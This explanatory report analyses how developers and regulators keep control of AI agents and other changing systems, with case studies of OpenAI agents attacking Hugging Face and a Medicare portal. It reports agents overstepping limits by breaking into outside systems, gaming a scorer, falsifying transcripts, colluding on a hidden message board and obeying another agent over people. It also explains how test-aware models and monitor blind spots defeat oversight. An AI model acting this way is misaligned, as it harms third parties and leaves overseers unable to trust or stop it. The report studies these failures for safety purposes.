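Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand and 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its context, while the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Because the comparison agent had no stored strategies, the results do not show how much of the change came from the strategies' content and how much from the added text. Shao and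 colleagues also measured safety every 10 training steps in models that trained on self-generated tasks. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps, the kind of change that regular testing can catch.

Most of these experiments used artificial pressure, a narrow set of goals, or models that developers have since replaced. They support testing an agent over runs as long as its real tasks, but they do not provide a drift rate that operators could use in calculations.

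### Freezing, gating and bounded change

The simplest response is to freeze the system. If an organisation never updates a program, its old test results still describe the program, and its users can keep relying on what they have learned. But the inputs and the right answers can still change. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board supposed that the engineers kept the alignment function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. An agent's context and stored memories can also change while its model is frozen, so the operator would have to clear those as well.

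Gating allows changes, but each one has to pass a test before release. This suits a program with a few updates a year. The test has to include the conditions that the new version will face. The simulations for Ariane 5 did not do this for the measuring units. A test can also miss small declines. With 2,000 cases, it measures an error rate of 2 per cent only to within about 0.6 percentage points either way. If every update raised the error rate by 0.2 points, each could pass when compared with the version before it, and the rate would double after ten updates. Comparing each version with a fixed standard prevents a worse version from becoming the baseline for the next. Organisations can weaken their safeguards through similar small steps.

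A system that adapts every few minutes cannot wait for nurses to check hundreds of cases. Engineers can instead test a range of settings in advance and let the system adjust itself within that range, as the water heater does. This works best with a few simple settings. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and engineers can test only the extremes if the system behaves predictably in between. A safe range is much harder to define for a language-model agent's memories, but its actions are easier to limit. Shao and colleagues describe a customer service agent that learns from past feedback to offer refunds nobody has asked for. A cap on refunds would limit the loss whatever the agent had learned, but it would not prevent harms the designers had not foreseen.

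The clinic could combine the three approaches by letting its program adjust the cut-off for "urgent" within a tested range, requiring a test for each new version, and freezing the program while it investigates an alarm. Regulators may also restrict which changes a developer can make after approval.

Any of these arrangements may require a return to an earlier version, which is safe only if the conditions for which it was approved still hold. Diemert and Weber set the same condition. If the clinic's error rate has doubled because of a new infection, the earlier version will mark the same coughs as routine, and nurses will need to read the messages until a corrected version is ready.

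## An AI developer's control over its own agents

A company that runs AI agents on its own code and computers is the controller of those agents. It sets their permissions, reviews their work and can stop them, and it learns about their behaviour from tests, logs and staff reports. Unlike a water heater, the agents can change what the company uses to control them, such as the programs that test the next model.

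### What a developer can get wrong about an agent

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to a person in charge of a system that contains an AI. That person's process model can be wrong about the AI's goals, abilities or changes in behaviour, or about whether it behaves the same way outside a test.

A mistake about goals can begin in training. Suppose the developer wants an agent to pursue one goal but rewards it for another that is easier to measure. If no test separates the two, staff will treat them as the same until the agent meets a situation in which they differ. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package in training without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward.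 Barrett and colleagues also describe an error that checking the reward would not reveal, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal because pursuing it happened to earn the same reward.

Staff can underestimate an agent's abilities because new ones emerge after testing, or because the agent performs below its ability in the tests. Staff then rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. If they overestimate its abilities, they give it work it cannot do and may have no one ready to take over. A correct estimate can also become outdated when the developer updates the agent or when its tasks start to differ from those it was trained on.

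An agent that recognises a test and behaves well only during it makes the test result itself misleading. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in real use, and a test catches 90 per cent of those models and passes all the others. A model that passes then has only a 1.1 per cent chance of being a bad one. But if 80 per cent of the bad models recognise the test, a bad model passes with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the chance that a model which passes is bad becomes

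$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.82}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.82} \approx 0.084.$$

The test has barely lowered the figure from the original 10 per cent. Repeating it cannot bring the figure below about 8.2 per cent, because the models that recognise the test pass every time.

Barrett and colleagues derived their list by reasoning about a generic control loop, so it can help an analyst look for errors but does not show how common each one is. They also left out groups of interacting agents and the layers of management above the person in charge.

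### A control structure built from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed those layers of management and defined loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company with a working stop button can still lose control if staff press it too late.

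The analysis describes a generic AI developer, reconstructed from published safety frameworks, descriptions of monitoring, and laws. In its main diagram, a safety and security team oversees a software engineer and a coding agent. The team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions and stop it. The agent in turn controls the company's code by writing code and running commands.

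Carlucci and colleagues assumed that the company already has substantial safeguards: some agents run in restricted environments, automated monitors check their activity, and people review their code before it enters the shared codebase. They then applied STPA and two other methods. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts search a written plan for missing controllers, commands and feedback. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they look for harm that could arise when ordinary variations in work combine, even if every control works as designed.

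STECA requires a document describing how the company intends to operate. AI developers do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. The sources describe rule enforcement in some detail but give little information about who is responsible for the rules. They do not specify who maintains the policy on what a model may access, assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, pauses a model when confidence in it falls, or reports incidents to the regulator.

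The sources name four safeguards that enforce a policy: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security properties, and restricted environments. But they do not specify who writes the policy and keeps it current. Code reviewers judge each change separately, so fifty small exceptions could pass review without anyone considering their combined effect.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that the sources identify someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table of control relationships weakens this claim, since it lists the executive safety officer as having authority to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. A narrower gap remains, because the sources don't identify anyone whose job is to pause a model already in use.

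As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a developer that has not publicly said who is responsible for a job may still have assigned it to someone. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has, but an employee could find out by asking who would stop a particular model if it had to be stopped tonight.

### The stop command that comes too late

The STPA identifies eight hazards, one of which is that agents act faster than the people overseeing them can detect a problem and intervene. One of the unsafe control actions it lists is that the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have received the warning late, or recognised the problem at once but needed approval to act. If automated systems have already picked up the output, stopping the agent does not undo the harm.

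OpenAI has publicly described a delay of about 30 minutes between an agent's interaction and human review. Carlucci and colleagues do not give a rate of action, but suppose the agent acts once every ten seconds. The number of actions that pass before review is the lag $L$ divided by the time $\tau$ between actions:

$$N = \frac{L}{\tau} = \frac{30 \times 60}{10} = 180.$$

If the reviewer then needs another 30 minutes to get permission to stop the agent, the number of actions doubles to 360. The delay can also be longer because monitoring, as publicly described, takes place after a session ends, and some agents work for hours or days. An action at the start of an eight-hour session would be reviewed 8.5 hours later, after the agent had taken another 3,060 actions.

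To let no more than five actions pass, the company would have to cut the lag to 50 seconds or slow the agent to one action every six minutes. Few companies would accept an agent that slow. Carlucci and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep working but holding back its outputs until oversight catches up. This helps only with outputs that the company can hold back. A message to another company's server takes effect once it is sent, so the company has to check it before the agent sends it.

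The number of actions is a crude measure of danger, because one deletion may do far more harm than 180 edits to a private draft. But the number does show why a monitor may detect every bad action and still prevent none.

### How safeguards erode

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the erosion of safeguards as migration towards the boundary of safe operation. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and each small saving tends to move the work closer to that boundary. Nobody can see exactly where the boundary is until someone crosses it. Several layers of defence make it harder to see, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

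The organisational scholar Scott Snook studied a case in which this process ended in disaster. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were on a routine flight in a no-fly zone that both services were there to protect. Air traffic controllers aboard a radar aircraft were responsible for both pairs.

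Leveson also analyses this accident in *Engineering a Safer World*. The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters often went in earlier. Inside the zone, the helicopters stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters, partly because their radios were not compatible, and the controllers had grown used to this. The helicopters also transmitted an identification code meant for outside the zone. The fighter pilots therefore expected no friendly aircraft, got no valid reply to their electronic identification query and could not hear the helicopters' crews. They flew past for a visual check and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

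Snook called the underlying process practical drift, the gradual separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the worst day, when every group depends on the others. On most days the groups hardly affect one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work, and nothing goes wrong. When they suddenly depend on one another, each follows its own practice but expects the others to follow the written rules. The fighter pilots' process model of the zone matched the written procedure rather than everyday practice.

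Disciplining the last person in such a chain does not remove the cause. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI, in which a developer relaxes its rules because a period without accidents seems to show that they were unnecessary. The developer may only have been lucky. Audits can compare practice with the written procedure, but the auditor then has to decide which of the two to change. Some written rules are unworkable, and enforcing them strictly would lead people to find new workarounds.

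### Four ways in which working safeguards degrade

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to divide work with a coding agent into six functions, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They asked what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within acceptable limits, and found four patterns.

Several controls can weaken together because staff are under the same pressures to work faster and deal with fewer alarms. They may add exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. Together they miss 1 in 1,000. If each check's miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, together they miss 8 in 1,000. A manager who looks at one check at a time sees a doubling, although eight times as many harmful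 changes get through. The increase is larger still if the checks come to miss the same changes.

The second pattern begins when the company replaces the model. The agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor still uses the thresholds that staff set for the old model. This mismatch can arise without gradual drift, and even before the new model has completed its tests if the company first releases it to its own staff.

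The third pattern builds up in the codebase. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and over several months its own work makes up a growing share of what it reads. It also writes tests and documentation, so if it consistently overlooks one kind of error, its tests may not catch that kind of error either.

In the fourth pattern, a reviewer reads the explanation the agent submits with its code, and may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Giving reviewers more time would not remove this effect. A company could have reviewers write down what a change does before they see the explanation, though this would slow reviews somewhat.

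Carlucci and colleagues discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They used a language model to help generate candidate patterns. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but the researchers had no operational data, only public descriptions of how work is supposed to proceed. They present the four patterns as possibilities that a developer should check against its own records.

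### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full abilities.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, each in a restricted environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. Their study focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover how the company had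 responded to earlier warnings. The evidence for what staff knew comes from OpenAI's own account.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service on May 12. By May 26, some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

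On July 4, the agents' heavy activity made the shared service unavailable. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The repairs also erased the message board. The leaders of the response had evidence of a compromised service, but they did not know the board existed or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

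The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had detected anything. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its systems. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had recovered, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

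The agents also had a wrong picture of the process they were trying to control. They were trying to get a high score, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, because the published description of the test included such a check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and received credit. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked.

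| Who | What they took to be true | What was so | How long the difference lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI's security response | The agents worked separately and without open internet access | Agents exchanged messages from May 12 and reached the internet by May 26 | Until July 20, about eight weeks after the first internet access, apart from a few days after July 5 |
| Agents with a flag they had not earned | The scorer would check how they had obtained it | OpenAI's scorer did not check this | For days, with no sign that anyone corrected it |
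| An agent that had paused over an attack | Another agent's go-ahead was authorisation | No person had authorised the attack | It resumed the attack on this basis |

The agent in the last row had noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face. It paused before running code there, but a second agent posted the go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent could not reliably tell a command from its controller from a message by another agent. Other agents recognised the attack as unethical and declined to take part.

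Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Staff need some tasks that an agent fails in order to measure the limits of its ability, but they had given these agents no acceptable way to report that a task could not be done.

### What the attack shows about the analysis

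The most damaging failure was in the feedback. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and of agents in many training runs, but they did not run on these evaluations. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that monitoring covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. The evaluations were not coding traffic, so the figure did not include them. A coverage figure is useful only with a list of the activities excluded from the total.

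OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. An alert is also not enough by itself, since the responders on June 27 received one, found its cause and let the run continue.

OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping when in doubt is the safer default when a pause loses only computing time. However, the agents on the second board posted an average of about 280 messages and files every half hour, so much can still happen before the deadline. The rule's effect also depends on whether "false" covers cases like the one in June, when the alert was accurate but staff judged the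 activity acceptable.

The stop command took time to reach every copy of the model. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the July 19 alert. It reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family by July 23, then found and shut down another version on July 29. It is developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. That promise supports the concern about the missing owner, since staff would hardly need such rules if everyone had known who held that authority.

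The evidence for the four patterns of degradation is weaker. The second pattern fits best, because OpenAI had tested its restricted environment, but the new model was persistent and capable enough to find previously unknown weaknesses. The June 27 decision resembles the erosion of a safeguard, but a single decision does not establish a trend, and OpenAI's account does not show staff loosening their rules over time. The attack provides no evidence for or against the patterns that concern code review.

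The attack also exposes a gap in the framework of Barrett and colleagues. An analyst who applied it to one agent at a time could have missed the danger, which came largely from agents sharing discoveries.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on July 30 that several of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest evaluation was in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

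In a misconfigured evaluation, the environment differs from the one staff intended. If the model is also told that everything it can reach is part of an exercise, it works from the same mistaken picture as the staff and may attack a real company while following its instructions correctly. Training a model to stay within its task would not prevent this, though it might have restrained the agents at OpenAI that recognised they had gone beyond theirs. Staff would need to check from inside the environment, before each run, which outside systems the model can reach.

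The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Without a log, an analyst cannot tell whether two misconfigurations were unrelated or resulted from the same weakness.

### Agents that shape the feedback

In the Warsaw accident, the wet runway contributed to misleading sensor readings that nobody intended. An agent with a model of its controller, however, can choose its behaviour according to what the controller will see. Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of harmful actions in tests. It will catch 95 per cent of the agent's harmful actions if they are a random sample of the same kinds of action. But if the agent can find out which kinds the monitor misses and take only those, the monitor will catch none, even though its measured accuracy is unchanged.

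The agents at OpenAI tried to influence their feedback. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated showed, in places, a different command from the one that had run. All the cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both findings could be true if the transcripts and those logs are separate records. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer.

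The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their own information about the incident therefore also passed through automated filters, one of the hazards Carlucci and colleagues list.

FRAM is poorly suited to agents of this kind. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions and that nobody is working against the controls. Carlucci and colleagues state this limit and note that none of their four patterns requires a scheming agent. Their STPA scenarios do include fabricated feedback and an agent that works around a restriction. An analyst using STPA can ask whether the agent is able to change each reading. If it is, the company needs a second source that the agent cannot reach.

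Barrett and colleagues give several reasons to think the approach can extend to such agents. Engineers designed STPA for systems that include people, who also understand their situation and sometimes deceive their supervisors. Organisations manage this through layers of control, so a chief executive can direct thousands of employees who collectively know far more than any one person. The July attack also shows that agents can have an inaccurate model of their controller. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and OpenAI reports that their written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts at deception.

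The case against extending it rests on differences between AIs and employees that Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge. An AI may act much faster than an employee, may have been trained under much stronger pressure to achieve its goal, and may deceive on a much larger scale. The chief executive also depends on employees who can disagree with one another and report misconduct, whereas copies of one model may share the same faults. Some of OpenAI's agents objected to the attack, but only on the message board. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as it reflects what the agent is going to do. An analyst can also list only the forms of interference that someone has thought of, and the agents in July found weaknesses that the system's defenders had not known about.

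The approach therefore seems usable for present agents where the company has at least one source of feedback that arrives in time and that the agents cannot alter. Hugging Face's own investigation was beyond the agents' control and helped OpenAI identify the attack, but it came after the harm. It is not known whether such a source would exist for a much more capable system, and Barrett and colleagues say that no evidence about this can exist yet. They suggest that the analysis might still be valuable if it found no workable way to control a proposed system, because the designers would then have a reason not to build it.

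## Keeping regulators informed about systems that change

A regulator is a controller whose commands are rules, approvals, recalls and suspensions. It relies on a process model of products that other organisations build and alter. Most of its feedback comes from those organisations, which may profit from misleading it. Even an honest company can leave the regulator with an inaccurate model by reporting a change late, or by reporting it to officials who don't make the decisions it affects.

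### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS activated only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres, when the angle was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

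In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test flights had shown poor handling near a stall. The tail has less effect at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It also removed the requirement for a high g-force, since a slow stall does not produce one. A false reading from a single angle sensor could now trigger MCAS. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS could move it again seconds later.

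The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft, but not all of the FAA staff involved knew about this change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it. Key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they did not.

That same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed because they understood that it acted only in manoeuvres an airline pilot would hardly ever fly. In November he came across the low-speed version in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He did not correct the officials' understanding, according to facts Boeing accepted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. A jury acquitted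 him of fraud in 2022.

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX model on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). It amended an existing certificate because the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737. This kind of review concentrates on what differs from the earlier model, so the FAA's understanding of the aircraft depended heavily on Boeing's account of the differences. FAA training officials did not require a simulator session for pilots moving to the new model.

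Some FAA offices knew about the more powerful MCAS and others did not. An international panel that the FAA convened after the accidents found that the agency's staff had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA needed a list of the decisions that relied on the old description of MCAS, so that it would revisit each one whenever the description changed.

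Boeing's own judgement also affected how closely officials looked. Good Morning America reported House investigators' preliminary finding that Boeing had failed to class MCAS as a safety-critical system. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five factors named in the committee's final report: production pressures, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation (referring to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf), and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), which announced the report, also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

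The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* gives a separate timeline for a second fault, which Boeing was slow to report. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which most customers had not bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later software update. It did not tell the FAA until after the first crash, more than a year later.

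That crash, of a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018, gave the FAA strong feedback. A false angle reading had set off MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the sea. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to a stabiliser that moved by itself. It estimated in its own risk analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, yet it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came 132 days after the first and brought the death toll to 346. By then the FAA understood MCAS much better, but the command it had chosen worked only if every crew recognised the problem in time.

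Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input, and about later changes to those systems. The law covers the information that was missing in 2016, but it does not by itself ensure that the office receiving this information shares it with the other offices.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

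The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The delay between the breach and the government's response had three parts. In Australian Eastern time, they were as follows.

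| What was happening | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | June 19 | August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | August 12 | September 10 | 29 |
| The report had not reached the Prime Minister's office | September 10 | September 19 | 9 |

The first figure is an upper limit, since the documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the time from breach to notification as 84 days, counting from June 18, the US date of the breach, to the Australian date of OpenAI's email. The count is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

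OpenAI detected the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government had missed it.

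OpenAI attributes the 29 days that followed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him accepting that they should have gone directly to ministers.

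They had instead written to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later, during its daily check, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The email described the flaw fairly clearly, but the routine for that inbox had no step for separating an AI company's report of its own agent's break-in from an ordinary tip-off.

If $T$ is the time from an event to the point at which someone with authority can act, then

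$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{route}} = 54 + 29 + 9 = 92 \text{ days}.$$

Most reporting laws shorten only the time between finding an incident and reporting it. OpenAI found the breach on August 12, so a 15-day limit starting that day would have brought the report forward to August 27, 69 days after the breach. A 72-hour limit would have reduced the delay to 57 days, and even an immediate report would have come 54 days after the breach.

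OpenAI has since tried to reduce the first two terms. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training and would notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. KBC reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is a large improvement if the monitors usually detect such breaches, but any they miss will still go unnoticed until the next retrospective search.

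### What companies must report, and how soon

Existing laws differ in what they treat as reportable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The EU AI Act regulates high-risk systems, including AI used for purposes such as hiring and AI built into regulated products. NHTSA collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles. Many other countries approve vehicles under rules drawn up through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most capable AI models.

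| Regime | What the company must report | Time limit | Change that triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A "substantial modification" not planned in the original assessment |
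| US automated vehicles | Crashes | 5 days for serious ones; monthly for many others | None |
| UNECE vehicle approvals | Critical incidents and safety gaps found in service | When they occur | A software update that affects an approved system |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; risk summaries for internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries about every 3 months | A new or substantially changed model needs a published report but no approval |
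| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | No approval needed |

Several of these duties are recent or have yet to begin. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Omnibus, came into force on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, regulators cannot count on the feedback described in the EU row of the table. The five-day limit for US automated vehicles dates from June 2025. Before that, companies had one day to report a serious crash. Cruise filed a prompt report under that rule but left out the dragging.

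The reporting period normally starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. This is fair to companies, since they cannot report events they don't know about, but a company that looks less carefully also has less to report. FDA rules address part of this problem. For the 30-day report, they treat a manufacturer as aware when any of its employees is, so it cannot delay the start by keeping the news from its managers. The AI Act addresses another part by requiring post-market monitoring, which means that providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. A regulator can check, before any incident occurs, whether this monitoring exists.

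The threshold for a report matters as much as the deadline. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody and exposed mostly aggregate statistics, so it probably fell outside the definition, although it showed that an agent would break into a government server to finish a research task. A regulator that receives reports only of severe harm gets few reports, and gets them late. UNECE's rules for automated lane keeping also require manufacturers to report safety-relevant gaps found in service, and safety performance indicators could reveal such gaps before a crash.

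Many of these duties begin only when a product goes on the market, but the agents that broke into Medicare's portal and Hugging Face were running internal tests. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries to the state describing catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries would give a regulator some view of unreleased models, but each company decides which risks to assess.

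Australia is considering a broader trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation from the government's rapid review to consider time-bound reporting "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The government accepted this and 17 other recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). How much this shortens the delay depends on how many days the eventual law gives companies to notify the regulator.

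### Approving changes in advance

If every software update needed a new approval, companies would postpone useful corrections, and the regulator would spend its time on trivial updates. The FDA's predetermined change control plan is a way to avoid this. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the procedure for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

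Suppose a program detects eye disease in photographs from one model of camera. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for two other cameras, provided each new version still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed set of images. The manufacturer could not release a version under the plan if it found only 88 per cent. Using the program on children would also fall outside the plan.

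The FDA then knows the limits within which the program may change, but not which version a particular clinic is using, because the manufacturer records the changes in its own files and doesn't submit each one. This works if every version within the limits is acceptable. A broader plan further reduces the number of applications, but it leaves the FDA more uncertain about the product in use.

The AI Act has a similar exemption. Changes that a provider specifies at the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, even for a system that continues to learn. Other changes count if they affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

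In both regimes, the company is usually the first to decide whether a change is important enough to report. Boeing was in the same position in 2016. Its engineers saw low-speed MCAS as an extension of a function the FAA already knew about, and a requirement to report only "significant" changes might not have covered it. A safer reporting rule would depend on facts that leave less room for judgement. For MCAS, these could have included any increase in how far the software could move a control surface, or any reduction in the number of sensors needed to activate it.

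Vehicle rules offer another partial remedy. Under UNECE's regulation on software updates, an identifier links a vehicle's software to the systems that an authority has approved. An inspector can compare the identifier in a car with the approval, so the authority doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's account alone. The identifier does not show whether an update made the car less safe. In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own compliance with federal standards, so an automated vehicle's software can change without federal review. A company must notify the federal agency within five working days of finding a safety defect, but this rule relies on the company to make the finding.

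### A wider analysis

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that regulators and designers should use Leveson's methods together. A hazard analysis would cover an AI system's software, the people the system affects and the institutions that use it. The results would shape the technical design and the division of responsibilities among companies, users and public bodies. Constraints can include laws and workplace practices, such as making it safe for employees to report hazards.

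Dobbe's main example is a government that did not adequately understand its own programme. The Dutch authorities used a risk classification system when checking claims for childcare benefits, and they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe concludes that the process model should have included what a false accusation would do to a family. The authorities could then have derived safety constraints from it, including a proper way to challenge a decision.

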